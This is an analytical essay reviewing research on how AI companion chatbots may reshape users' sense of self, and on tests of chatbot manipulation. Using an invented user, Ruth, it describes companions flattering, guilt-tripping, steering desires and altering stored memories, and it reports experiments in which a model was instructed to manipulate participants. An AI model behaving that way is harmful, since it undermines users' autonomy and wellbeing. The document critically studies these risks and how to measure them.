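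If a companion's contradictions made a user doubt her own account of herself, that account would become unstable. The companion might then redirect it, because, as Osler observes, someone who has lost trust in her own storytelling is more likely to accept another party's version. The hypothesis fails if users doubt the companion instead, which seems likely for many of them because people know that chatbots make mistakes. Such gaslighting also fits poorly with companions' sycophancy, so it is probably among the rarer of these mechanisms.

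### Narrowing the available stories

Osler uses "narrative railroading" to mean a narrowing of the ways a person can tell her own story. Players use "railroading" for something similar in video games that let them move in only one direction. Every culture supplies some stories and withholds others, so everyone experiences this narrowing to some degree, but Osler is concerned with tight constraints.

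In her example, a family always recalls one child's tantrums and never his kindness. They link the tantrums to a parent's anxiety and make him feel ashamed of them. By choosing which events to recall, how to connect them and what feelings to attach to them, they steer him towards the conclusion that he was a problem child. Railroading can differ from gaslighting in that the family may only be teasing and the child need not lose any confidence in his memory. He may even become surer of the story as the alternatives disappear.

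Osler developed the idea to describe fitness trackers and social media feeds, which can also create a feedback loop. Someone who looks at a few gym routines is shown more of them, and may start to see herself as a fitness fanatic whether or not she exercises. A companion's stored note that a user "puts others first" could have a similar effect.

"Should I do the summer orchestra course?" Ruth asks. "You'd love it," the companion replies, "though I know you'd worry about letting your pupils down." She had not thought about her pupils, but now she does, and she cancels her place. When she tells the companion the next day, it answers, "That's so you. Always thinking of everyone else." It then records the cancellation in its notes as more evidence that she puts others first.

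Osler notes that people may resist a story about themselves because they distrust its source or because it clashes with other stories they tell about themselves. She finds it easy to dismiss her mother's view that she is lazy, but harder to dismiss a week of missed targets on a fitness app. She also grants that a flawed story can be good for someone. For example, a woman who believes she is fit because she meets her step count may be happier and more active as a result.

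Railroading should first redirect a person's story and later make it rigid. Osler suggests that constant tracking contributes to this rigidity by encouraging people to think they have a fixed self for the data to uncover. To test for rigidity, researchers could ask users to interpret one episode from their lives in as many plausible ways as they can, both when they start using a companion and a year later. If users can still offer as many interpretations after a year, their stories have not become more rigid.

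Another test is whether people who use the same companion come to tell more similar life stories. Osler expects personalisation to make people more alike, because it works by sorting them into broad types. Detecting this would require comparing users with each other, because following only Ruth would not reveal it. Ruth herself would be unlikely to find out if she ended up describing herself in the same terms as many other users.

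### Leaving one's memories with a provider

In a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, a man called Otto uses a notebook in place of his failing memory. Osler retells Robert Clowes's updated version, in which Cloud-Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, keeps a list of his favourite places in New York in an app. The company moves to a subscription model without his knowledge, and the free version replaces his list with popular tourist sites. He still trusts the app completely, but it no longer contains his own preferences. Osler imagines him switching to a chatbot that reminds him of whatever he has told it.

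For Ruth, the stored items would include decisions and interpretations as well as places. Her words in April were "I can't forgive him tonight", but an update later shortened the stored notes and removed "tonight". When she asks, "What did I decide about writing to my ex-husband?", the companion replies, "You decided you couldn't forgive him." Ruth accepts this answer, writing, "Oh, I suppose I did."

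Ruth's memory works and she has a sister, so she depends on the app much less than Cloud-Otto does. But she often tells the companion things at midnight that she has told no one else, so nobody else can correct its record of them.

Osler cites Anna Bortolan's suggestion that stored records can support a person's sense of who she is during depression. A mood diary might show her that earlier episodes lifted after a few weeks. But Osler adds that such a diary might hold back someone who has been depressed for years and is trying to see herself as a happy person.

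The effect on a user's account of herself therefore depends on what happens to the companion's records. If the company changes them without her noticing, the changes redirect her account. If she relied on the records and they vanish, her account may become unstable. If they preserve an old version of it too faithfully, it may become rigid. None of this will happen to people who know their own past well enough without the companion. If users give the same account of a past decision before and after someone alters the records, they do not depend on them.

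### Anticipating what a person wants

The mechanisms so far concern how Ruth interprets her life, but Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025), in *The Intercepted Self*, are more concerned with what she wants. They hold that a person has no finished self before her relationships with people and things, and becomes who she is through them. An AI system that predicts her next move can act before she does, which they call interception. They describe it in three areas of life, or "spheres".

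The outermost sphere is what a person makes. If Ruth has a chatbot write her pupils' reports, she no longer makes the many small choices that would have marked them as hers. The contextual sphere is the situation in which she acts. An assistant that reads her calendar and answers her emails helps maintain that situation and, unlike a human secretary, has no situation of its own. Both kinds of interception may alter how she sees herself, but only indirectly.

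Schiller and colleagues place companions in the innermost sphere, self-relating, which is a person's relationship to her own desires. They argue that desires tie people to other people, objects and ideas, and that habits and life stories grow out of those ties. Human desire has no fixed object at first, so much of becoming someone is finding out what one wants. A companion that mirrors the user can help with this. But if the company optimises it to hold her attention, it may learn to predict what would captivate her, or to prompt desires that nothing else in her life would have produced. Public relations firms have tried to shape desires for decades, but they could not write to each customer every night and adjust the message to her replies.

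Suppose Ruth opens the app feeling restless. The companion writes, "You've seemed flat since Sunday. Do you miss having someone look after you?" She types "Maybe," and by the end of the evening she does miss it. Her restlessness could instead have become a wish to play more chamber music, or she might have realised she was hungry.

One reply is that people adopt desires from others all the time, and a desire becomes their own when they endorse it. Schiller and colleagues discuss this view, which comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. He contrasted a willing addict, who approves of his craving, with an unwilling one, who acts on the craving but rejects it. By this standard, Ruth's wish is her own if, on reflection, she is glad to have it. But she may reflect on it with the companion too, and then her approval is weak evidence that the wish is hers.

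Drawing on Jean-Paul Sartre, Schiller and colleagues argue that people come to know themselves partly by being seen from outside, and that even shame contributes to this. A companion has no standpoint of its own and responds from within the user's perspective. That may be why it feels so safe, but it is also a reason to doubt that it can help users know themselves as an outside observer does.

They describe two possible futures. In one, which they call the "essentialist self 2.0", the system keeps reinforcing a person's existing preferences because this makes her easier to predict. She finds it harder to notice that she wants something different, and her account of herself becomes rigid. In the other, the system exploits the fact that her desires can change and keeps finding new ones to hold her interest, which would presumably make her account of herself unstable. They also think companies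 might profit most from a mixture of the two.

A theory that allows for all of this risks fitting any result. It becomes testable if it predicts that the effect on users depends on the company's objective. Users' wishes should become more fixed when developers reward a system for accurate prediction, but could become more or less fixed when they reward long conversations, depending on what keeps users talking. If users changed in the same way whatever the objective, the theory would explain little. Schiller and colleagues offer it as a framework for asking questions and say that research on companions and self-relating is still limited.

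### What users could gain

Leuenberger's article gives the benefits more attention than most. One benefit is reflection, because a companion has no life of its own to talk about. The conversation stays on the user, which can prompt her to examine herself much as a diary does. She may also find it easier to tell a machine something embarrassing or shocking, or to repeat the same small grievance. Leuenberger thinks these conversations can expose inconsistencies and self-deception. This seems to conflict with her warning that companions are bad at correcting self-deception, but both could be true if the user corrects herself when she sees her own words written down.

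An affirming companion may also help a person whom others have belittled to form a fairer view of herself. Osler argues that when nobody engages with a lonely person's stories about herself, she can lose her sense of who she is as well as her company. A chatbot that responds to those stories might restore some of that sense and make her self-narrative more stable.

The third benefit is exploration. Users can try out an idealised self or a different character, or express a side of themselves they have hidden from everyone they know. The man in the earlier example who had not yet come out to his family might first come out to a chatbot, at no risk.

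Suppose a user named Ruth asks her companion to pretend she finished college and to ask about her concert. It asks, "How did it go?" She types three long paragraphs about a recital in Vienna, then stops and writes, "The only bit I enjoyed inventing was the masterclass. I think I actually like teaching." The companion only asked a short question, so Ruth reached this conclusion herself, and she can check it against her next working day.

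Like therapy, exploration of this kind may make Ruth's story unstable for some weeks without harming her. If reflection and exploration work as Leuenberger hopes, users should get better at revising their stories, and people who know them well should recognise them in the revised versions. The hope would be misplaced if users reported many insights but their friends saw no truth in them.

The risks Leuenberger describes come largely from the same features. A companion seldom responds to cruelty with anger, as a person would, so a user who bullies it may conclude that his behaviour is acceptable. A relationship that demands no empathy may also leave him out of practice with people. Another risk comes from other people, who often look down on those who love a chatbot. Their mockery makes it hard for a user to be at ease with that part of himself.

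One of her remedies is to let users adjust how agreeable the companion is. This would help users who suspect they are being praised too much, but it would do less for those who believe the praise, since they have no obvious reason to lower the setting.

| Mechanism | Expected change in the self-narrative | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Co-construction | Redirected, usually slightly | What users tell other people does not depend on what the companion asks about |
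| Deference | Redirected | Users accept only the interpretations they like |
| Constant confirmation | Rigid if the story was settled, unstable if it was changeable | Users of agreeable and disagreeing companions respond equally well to contrary evidence |
| Narrative gaslighting | Unstable, then perhaps redirected | Contradictions make users doubt the companion, not themselves |
| Narrative railroading | Redirected, then rigid | Long-term users can interpret an episode in as many ways as before, and users' stories do not converge |
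| Memories held by a provider | Redirected by unnoticed changes, unstable after a loss, rigid if old records dominate | Users' accounts of their past stay the same when the notes change |
| Interception of desires | Rigid or unstable, depending on the company's objective | Users' wishes change in the same way whatever the objective |
| Reflection and exploration | Easier to revise, with authorship intact | Users report insights that people who know them well do not recognise |

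## What manipulation tests measure and what they leave out

Developers and researchers test whether chatbots manipulate people, and some of these tests would detect a few of the mechanisms above, such as narrative gaslighting. But they mostly score single messages, beliefs or conversations, and none of the tests described here measures whether a real user's account of herself has changed.

### Google DeepMind's experiments

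*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine experiments that Google DeepMind ran on its model Gemini 3 Pro. Its definition of manipulation matches the earlier one, persuasion that subverts a person's reasoning, except that the persuasion must be deliberate. In practice, the researchers score what the model writes, so a sentence that plays on guilt counts whether or not anyone planned it. The tests can therefore detect manipulation by a companion that nobody meant to be manipulative, even though the definition seems to exclude it.

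They distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm is the wrong done by subverting someone's reasoning, and on their view all manipulation involves it. Outcome harm is the bad result that may follow if the manipulation changes what the person believes or does in a way that is against her interests. When Ruth's companion says it is hurt by how little she trusts it, that is a process harm even if she laughs it off. If she stops phoning her sister because of it, there is probably an outcome harm too.

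The experiments involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, recruited through crowd-working platforms. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or chose between two invented health supplements, answering on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others had at least five exchanges with Gemini, which argued for one side without revealing that this was its goal. The researchers had told the model to use manipulative tactics with half of this group, and not to deceive anyone or make things up with the other half. Afterwards everyone gave a second rating.

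A belief counted as flipped if it crossed the midpoint to the side the model or the cards favoured. For people already on that side, or exactly at the midpoint, it counted as strengthened if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so someone who began at 60 out of 100 in favour of a policy had to reach 80. The researchers also gave participants the chance to act, for example by signing a petition, asking to see an adviser, or giving up some of their bonus for a cause or a supplement.

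The effects were largest in finance. Among people whose initial choice the model was supposed to strengthen, 49% of those who faced the manipulative version moved far enough to count, compared with 17% of those who read cards. That is an odds ratio of 4.76 (the odds of a result in one group divided by the odds in another, so 1 means no difference). For the version without manipulative instructions, the ratio was 3.53. For flipped opinions on policy, the ratios were 2.10 for the manipulative version and 1.83 for the other. Results for health were mixed. The manipulative version flipped somewhat more preferences than the cards did (1.42), but the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening them (0.73).

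People's actions changed less than their beliefs. The odds of signing a petition rose by about a third with the manipulative version and by about a quarter with the other version. Neither version reliably affected what people did about supplements. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two.

A short chat can move people more than a set of one-sided cards, at least when the subject is a fund they have never heard of. A woman's view of her marriage is presumably harder to change in five exchanges. The figures also combine the effects of manipulation and honest argument, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call this measure "persuasive efficacy".

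The researchers measured process harm by having another language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, blaming an out-group, casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user, and casting doubt on the user's own perception. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the other. The two versions were about equally good at changing people's minds about policy, so the number of manipulative tactics was a poor guide to their effect. People changed their minds less in conversations containing appeals to fear or guilt, which could mean that these appeals backfire or that the model used them more when people were already resisting.

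### Tests without human subjects

Most other tests use either no user or a simulated one played by a language model. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) instruct a model to persuade a simulated user of a given statement, which may be a harmless fact, a conspiracy theory or an incitement to violence. A second model then judges whether each message is an attempt to persuade. The test doesn't measure whether the attempt succeeds, because a message that fails on one person might work on another. This is a sensible way to test whether a model will follow harmful instructions, but it provides little evidence about Ruth's companion, which hasn't been instructed to persuade her of anything.

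For *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) used Reddit posts about AI companions to list things that users say and do, then had three language models generate 368 matching prompts. In one, the user tells the chatbot that nobody else truly understands them. They gave the prompts to four models, and another language model labelled each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining a boundary or doing neither. Flattery and attempts to keep the user talking both counted as reinforcing companionship. All four models reinforced companionship more often than they maintained boundaries.

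In *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user presses a companion towards a particular kind of bad behaviour, such as control or manipulation, and a judge labels the whole dialogue safe or unsafe. Across ten models, the unsafe share rose from 9.8% in one-turn dialogues to 28.1% in seven-turn dialogues. This shows that one-turn tests miss many failures. It doesn't show that companions get worse as a relationship develops, because a longer dialogue gives the model more chances to fail. If every reply carried the same independent risk of 9.8%, about half of the seven-turn dialogues would have been unsafe.

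*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) may be the most relevant test for self-narratives. Its simulated user confides more only when the companion earns it, and some of the conversations concern identity and the meaning of life. The test rates companions on ten skills, including "calibrated challenge", roughly the ability to disagree with someone kindly and at the right moment. A companion that always agreed with a user about their divorce would therefore score lower. Even the best models were relatively weak at this skill. But the researchers also gave each simulated user fixed traits to keep the character consistent. This allows a fair comparison between companions, but leaves little room for the simulated user's sense of self to change.

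| Test | What receives a score | Time span | Outcome recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | One belief and two possible actions per person; each reply in the policy chats | One chat of at least five exchanges | Belief flipped or strengthened, action taken, tactic present |
| Kowal and colleagues | One message | One simulated conversation | Attempt to persuade, no attempt, or refusal |
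| Kaffee and colleagues | One reply | One prompt | Reinforces companionship, maintains a boundary, or neither |
| Liao and colleagues | One simulated dialogue | One, three, five or seven turns | Safe or unsafe |
| Liu and colleagues | The companion's conduct in one simulated dialogue | One session of 20 turns | Ratings of ten skills, and how deeply the simulated user confided |

*Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a partial exception because its simulations run for 30 days, but it too scores the companion's behaviour towards a simulated user.

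### What EU law counts as harmful manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues point out that European law defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcome. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans systems that use subliminal or manipulative techniques, or that exploit people's vulnerabilities, only if they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". The ban on manipulative techniques also applies only if they lead a person to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The Act's preamble explains significant harm in terms of important adverse effects on physical health, psychological health or financial interests. It includes harms that accumulate over time and harms the company did not intend.

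The EU's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks they should assess. It describes the risk as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

Ruth's case fits neither text well. Her companion led her to cancel a summer orchestra course, which she might not otherwise have done, but that is hardly a significant harm. If her self-narrative became so unstable that she fell ill, the Act might apply. If the companion redirected it and left her healthy, solvent and content, it is hard to see what harm a regulator could identify. She is not a high-stakes decision-maker either. Millions of users like her would be a large population, but "strategic" does not easily describe an effect that nobody planned.

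China's rules for human-like AI services come closer to addressing the problem. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rules recognise the effects of sustained emotional interaction and call for preventing overdependence. But a user can depend on a companion without it changing how she sees herself, and the reverse is also possible.

Akbulut and colleagues chose to look for harms below the EU's threshold. They argue that inflicting significant harm on participants would be unethical, and that small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society.

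### Why a changed self could pass these tests

Suppose Ruth rates the statement "I put others first" at 60 out of 100, and each week's conversations raise her rating by two points. After ten weeks her rating is 80, which Google DeepMind's researchers would count as a strengthened belief. But if they tested only a single week, they would find a change of two points and would not count it. Whether small changes add up like this is an open question. They might fade between conversations or reach a limit, and testing one conversation cannot show whether they do.

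Scoring beliefs one at a time can also miss a change in someone's self-narrative. As Ruth's two versions of leaving music college showed, the narrative can change while no single rating moves much. To detect that change, a researcher would have to ask the person to tell the story.

These tests also depend on a target chosen in advance. If researchers know that the model is promoting a riskier fund, they can count the people who move towards it. A companion optimised to keep users talking may not push them towards any particular belief. It might make one user more certain that she is a victim and another more certain that she is a saint. An unstable self-narrative is the hardest outcome to detect this way, because a person who keeps changing her mind about herself doesn't move consistently towards any one target.

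The researchers did not set out to measure identity, so it would be unfair to blame them for leaving it out. Akbulut and colleagues name companionship, romance and mental health as settings that may need their own tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that research has shifted towards subtler manipulation, such as sycophancy and emotional exploitation, but that ethical concerns make realistic tests difficult. For example, it would be unethical to subject someone to six months of guilt-tripping to study the effects.

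### Judging a change by the values it changed

More ambitious research could fix most of these problems by asking users about their whole story, over months, without deciding beforehand what would count as a change. The researchers would then know how Ruth had changed, but they would still have to judge whether the change was bad for her. The obvious standard for that is her own values.

Akbulut and colleagues assess outcome harm by asking whether a change is against the person's own interests. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) bases its framework on users' values. On its account, a conversation with an AI disempowers someone to the extent that it makes her beliefs less accurate, her value judgements less true to her values, or her actions less consistent with those values. This works well for a single conversation, because few people's values change in an evening.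 If Ruth values honesty and sends her ex-husband a devious message that a chatbot drafted, she can see the mismatch the next morning. Some users in the study regretted sending such messages, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Over six months, though, the values themselves can change. Suppose that in January Ruth wants to perform again and likes her sister's bluntness. By June she cares most about being needed and finds her sister harsh. The companion has left her much worse off by her January values, but it has helped her by her June values, and she would happily recommend it. A test that judges the companion by her current values can miss how much those values have changed.

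This problem matters more than the others because a longer test does not solve it and may make it worse. The more completely a companion changes what its users value, the fewer of them will regret it. User satisfaction, regret and complaints would therefore be least informative when the companion had the greatest effect.

A person's values before a change and her values after it are both unreliable standards for judging whether the change harmed her. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a test of "reflective endorsement", which asks whether a person supports the whole course of a change when she judges it by the preferences she has at the end. The paper acknowledges that the answer depends on when one asks, and that deciding how to find out what she endorses involves moral choices. Completely successful indoctrination would pass this test. But if we judged by earlier values, a man who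 dreaded being gay and is now glad that he came out would count as harmed.

A user who approves of how she has changed may be right to do so. People usually approve of how growing up, marriage and therapy have changed them, often with good reason. Her approval is only weak evidence that the companion did her no harm, but this argument provides no evidence that it harmed her.

### Harm that accumulates, and feelings that change with it

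Ifländer and colleagues argue that AI safety has neglected harms that arise because people have emotions, and they sort these harms partly by time. Single-turn harm comes from one bad reply, such as one that pushes someone in crisis towards self-harm. Multi-turn harm comes from prolonged exposure and can occur even if no single reply is objectionable. They say long-term harm differs in kind as well as duration, because it changes a person's expectations, emotional judgement and ultimately identity.

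The distinction between multi-turn and long-term harms is unclear. The paper's example of multi-turn harm is a teenager to whom a recommendation system showed more than 20,000 pieces of self-harm content, almost certainly over more than one sitting, and its summary table puts both kinds of harm in the same column. It is probably more useful to distinguish harm that a reviewer could find in one reply from harm that exists only in a pattern.

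One of the long-term harms they describe is affective self-alienation, in which a person's emotional responses gradually stop reflecting her own history of caring about things and come to reflect the system's influence. They compare it to what philosophers call adaptive preferences, where people come to want only what their circumstances allow, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. In their version, the person's feelings change first, rather than her beliefs or options.

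Suppose Ruth used to feel a pang whenever she passed the concert hall. Each time she mentioned it, her companion soothed her and turned the conversation to how much her pupils need her. After some months the pang has gone. It was painful, but it was also how she noticed that she still wanted to perform. Ifländer and colleagues argue that because emotions direct attention, a person who has lost such a feeling may be unable to see that she has lost anything. Ruth's self-narrative has been redirected, and she has also lost the feeling that might have made her object.

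This explains how a changed self could sincerely approve of the change, but it is an argument rather than a finding. Ruth would seem just as content if she had simply got over a disappointment. Parents and teachers had helped to form her earlier feelings, so those were not purely her own either. Without some way to tell alienation from recovery, the theory could be used to call any contented user a victim. Ifländer and colleagues conclude that researchers can't rely only on what users say at the time. A diary from January or a conversation with her sister might help, as might seeing how Ruth reacts when someone offers her a chance to perform.

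### Could scoring the process be enough?

A good reply to all this is that nobody needs to measure Ruth's self. If her companion tries to make her feel guilty for consulting her sister, it wrongs her whatever she later comes to value. A developer can look for such conduct before releasing a product, without waiting months or deciding what a healthy self-narrative looks like. Akbulut and colleagues give a similar reason for measuring process harm: the model's behaviour is what developers can reliably observe before release.

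Existing tests cover some of the ways a companion might destabilise a user's sense of self. Some test for casting doubt on the user's perception, which is close to narrative gaslighting. Tests for casting doubt on the people around the user could detect a companion that turns Ruth against her sister. Kaffee and colleagues' labels for flattery and Liu and colleagues' scores for calibrated challenge are relevant to constant confirmation.

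These tests would miss influence made up of unobjectionable messages. A companion uses none of the eight tactics when it asks about Ruth's apology and not her swim, or when it recalls only the memories that fit its picture of her. Developers could still treat this as a matter of process by scoring patterns across many sessions, such as how often a companion offers more than one interpretation, whether its stored notes all support the same view of the user, and what it does when the user disagrees. The reply is therefore stronger than the present tests make it look.

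The automated judge that Akbulut and colleagues used was about 95% accurate on clear examples, measured against ordinary human raters, but only 57% accurate on a set weighted towards difficult ones. The raters also disagreed with each other a good deal, so the judge's errors don't fully explain the lower figure. Slow influence by a friendly companion would consist mostly of difficult examples.

A list of forbidden tactics can also penalise a companion for doing what a good friend does. The definition of casting doubt on a user's perception includes questioning her perspective and her memory of events, which a good friend does when she says she was impossible to live with. Training a model to avoid everything on the list might make it more sycophantic and its users' stories about themselves more rigid.

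Some possible harms involve no manipulation, so a process test would miss them. If a company shuts down a companion that a user relied on to know who she was, her self-narrative may become unstable even if every message she received was honest. If another user asks every night to hear that her divorce was her husband's fault, it is debatable whether a companion that agrees has subverted her reasoning or merely done what she asked.

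Scoring how a companion tries to influence users still seems the best first safeguard, because developers can use it to stop plainly manipulative conduct without judging what kind of person a user ought to be. But in Google DeepMind's experiments, the frequency of manipulative tactics did not reliably predict who changed their mind. Developers will need evidence about which patterns in months of friendly conversation change people before they can know which ones are worth scoring.

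## Experiments on self-concept after a single conversation

In experiments that took each participant about 15 minutes, people rated their own personalities slightly differently after one short chat with an AI, and became surer that they were right in a quarrel if the AI took their side. It is much less clear what caused the first effect, or whether either effect has anything to do with a person's stable sense of who they are.

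### Nine minutes with GPT-4o

The most direct evidence comes from Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*. They examined whether people start to see themselves as more like the chatbot they are talking to, an effect the researchers call self-concept alignment.

The 92 participants, all US adults, first rated themselves on 12 good traits, such as cheerful and loyal, and 8 bad ones, such as jealous and stingy. Each then chatted by text with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for nine minutes on average. The researchers randomly gave half of them a list of personal topics, such as their most treasured memory, and the other half impersonal ones, such as why cats are so popular on the internet. After the chat, participants rated themselves on the same traits again.

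The researchers left GPT-4o with its default personality, which they measured by having the model fill in the same questionnaire 100 times and averaging the answers. It scored high on trustworthiness, sincerity and enthusiasm, and very low on jealousy and stinginess. A model's questionnaire answers need not match how it comes across in conversation, but here participants' ratings of the chatbot agreed closely with them (a correlation of 0.954). Li and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have been reporting what they expect any AI to be like.

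To measure how far a participant was from the chatbot, the researchers took the difference between the two ratings of each trait, ignored whether it was positive or negative, and added up all 20 differences:

D = |s₁ − a₁| + |s₂ − a₂| + … + |s₂₀ − a₂₀|

Here, *s* is the participant's rating of a trait and *a* is the chatbot's. If *D* is smaller after the chat, the participant has aligned with the chatbot.

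Suppose Ruth took part and there were only three traits. The chatbot's scores below are the real ones, rounded, and Ruth's are invented.

| Trait | GPT-4o | Ruth before | Difference | Ruth after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 79 | 60 | 19 | 66 | 13 |
| Loyal | 81 | 90 | 9 | 93 | 12 |
| Jealous | 9 | 30 | 21 | 27 | 18 |
| Total (D) | | | 49 | | 43 |

Ruth's ratings have moved 6 points closer to the chatbot's, an average of 2 points per trait. They changed by 12 points in total, but her loyalty rating moved away from the chatbot's, which offset part of the movement toward it on the other two traits. She also thinks better of herself on all three traits.

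The average distance fell from 4.188 to 3.832 (0.216 standard deviations) among the real participants who discussed personal topics. The drop from 4.545 to 4.384 among those who discussed impersonal topics was not statistically significant. The difference between the two groups was significant, but not strongly so (p = 0.026).

These distances look tiny beside Ruth's 49 because the researchers published the average ratings as fractions, such as 0.785 for GPT-4o's cheerfulness, although the sliders ran from 0 to 100%. A fall of 0.356 across 20 traits is therefore 0.0178 per trait, or about 1.8 points on a 100-point slider. The group with impersonal topics moved about 0.8 points per trait, so personal topics made a difference of roughly one point.

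That change is small compared with the other variation in the data. Participants' ratings of a given trait moved up or down by an average of 7.8 points between the first and second questionnaires, and two participants' ratings typically differed by about 27 points.

Participants who exchanged more messages aligned more (r = 0.245). But they could stop whenever they liked after the first five minutes, so people who warmed to the chatbot may have both stayed longer and changed more. In the personal-topic group, 72% said they had noticed no change in how they saw themselves. Li and colleagues conclude that most people were unaware of the alignment, but the average shift was under two points, so there was little to notice.

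The researchers searched all 1,919 turns of conversation and found only 13 that mentioned any of the 20 traits, so the chatbot did not produce the shift by telling people what they were like. This makes the result more surprising, but also makes the experiment quite unlike Ruth's evenings with a companion that interprets her character outright. It doesn't test deference, narrative railroading or any other mechanism that works through interpretations.

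Li and colleagues describe the shifts as short-term but think they could accumulate. If they do, there must be a limit. One chat about personal topics closed about 8.5% of the gap between the participants and the chatbot. If every later chat closed as much, a dozen would close it completely, and someone who chatted daily would have the same measured personality as GPT-4o within two weeks. Presumably the effect shrinks with repetition or fades between chats, or the chatbot caused only part of it. The researchers measured nothing after the second questionnaire, so they can't distinguish between these possibilities.

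### Convergence with and without a conversation

People have a similar effect on each other. In *Self-views converge during enjoyable conversations*, Welker, Wheatley and colleagues (2024) put people into groups of four and had each person talk to the other three in turn. After a ten-minute conversation, partners' ratings of their own traits tended to be more alike than before. Pairs that converged more also enjoyed talking more. Li and colleagues based their procedure on this study.

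The original study had no comparison group of people who didn't talk. *Not only self-views but also any ratings converge without conversations* (Izuma and Kakinuma, 2025) showed that it needed one, because ratings can converge without a conversation. The first time someone rates herself on 60 traits, some of her answers are hasty or uncertain, and the second time she is more consistent. Random error makes two people's ratings look more different than they are, so when the error shrinks, the ratings converge even if neither person has changed her mind, provided the two were broadly alike to begin with.

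Izuma and Kakinuma showed this first in a simulation and then with real people, who rated themselves on the traits, did arithmetic for about ten minutes and rated themselves again. Their self-ratings converged even though they had been told not to communicate with anyone. In a second study, people's ratings of how positive or negative the trait words were also converged, although those ratings have nothing to do with the self.

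In *Reply to Izuma and Kakinuma*, Welker, Wheatley and Meyer (2025) recruited 64 people to rate themselves twice, at least a day apart, without a conversation in between. Their self-ratings also converged, but those of people who had talked converged more, by 0.54 standard deviations over all their conversations and 0.28 after the first. The estimate for the first conversation is rather uncertain, as its margin of error nearly includes zero. Still, conversation does seem to bring people's self-ratings together, though by less than the original study suggested.

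Li and colleagues' experiment also lacked a group that didn't talk to the chatbot. If participants simply answered more consistently the second time, they would move closer to almost any fixed profile, including GPT-4o's. This may explain why the group that talked about cats and city planning also moved a little. But it should have affected both groups about equally, so it can't easily explain why the personal-topic group moved an extra point per trait. Because the researchers assigned topics at random, that difference is the experiment's best evidence that a conversation can affect self-concept.

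The evidence from Li and colleagues is more about conversation topics than about chatbots. The topics on the personal list included what people were grateful for and an accomplishment that made them proud. Recalling such things might change people's self-ratings just as much if they wrote them in a diary or told them to a stranger, but the study had no group that did either.

For the same reason, this experiment cannot show whether a chatbot changes people more than another person would. Li and colleagues' 0.216 is not directly comparable with the 0.28 for a first human conversation, because one figure compares people before and after a chat, while the other compares people who talked with people who did not.

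Whatever the size of its effect, a chatbot with a fixed default personality pulls all its users the same way, whereas two people who talk may both change, and each talks to someone else the next day. Li and colleagues worry that this could make millions of people's self-concepts more alike. Osler likewise expects the users of one system to end up telling similar stories about themselves.

The researchers tested the idea by comparing every participant in the personal-topic group with every other. The average distance between them fell from 5.319 to 5.065, or about 1.3 points per trait, and in the statistical test this fall looked almost certain to be real. But the test treated 1,035 pairs as separate observations, although they came from only 46 people. Each person appeared in 45 pairs, so a change in one participant's answers would change 45 distances at once. Some of the fall could also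 have come from more consistent answering, which Izuma and Kakinuma found among people who had talked to no one. The experiment therefore gives very little support to the claim about millions of users, though the claim could still be true.

### Alignment or higher self-regard?

GPT-4o has a flattering profile. It scored between 9 and 17 out of 100 on every bad trait, and well above the average participant on traits such as cheerfulness and enthusiasm. Someone who simply comes to think better of herself will therefore move towards that profile, as Ruth did in the invented example.

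The published averages for all 92 participants allow a rough check. On 16 of the 20 traits the average moved towards the chatbot's score, and on 16 it moved in a flattering direction. Fourteen traits are on both lists. The two explanations make different predictions only where the chatbot scored less favourably than the participants did, and the averages that help to decide between them are these four:

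| Trait | GPT-4o | Participants before | Participants after | Explanation it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 81.4 | 85.3 | 83.3 | Alignment |
| Affectionate | 65.6 | 69.5 | 68.7 | Alignment |
| Organised | 68.1 | 74.4 | 75.0 | Higher self-regard |
| Generous | 65.4 | 70.7 | 71.1 | Higher self-regard |

The four changes split evenly. The drop in loyalty is the largest of them and slightly favours alignment, but two points on one trait is weak evidence. Crankiness, hot temper and stinginess changed the most of all the traits listed, each falling by about six points, though people may well feel less cranky just after a pleasant chat.

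Other research makes the self-regard explanation more plausible. Rathje, Ye and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found that brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots led people to rate themselves further above average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy, although the conversations were not about the participants. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first of three experiments, in which 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views, one that questioned them or one with no special instructions, while a comparison group chatted about cats and dogs. The other two experiments each had more than a thousand participants and added newer models and other political topics.

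If hearing that she is right about gun control can improve a person's opinion of her own empathy, a friendly conversation about her proudest accomplishment could do the same, without her absorbing any of the chatbot's personality. If people do align with a chatbot's traits, a companion with a gloomy persona should make its users see themselves as gloomier, but if they just respond to approval, the persona hardly matters. Li and colleagues suggest an experiment that varies the chatbot's personality, which could decide between the two explanations.

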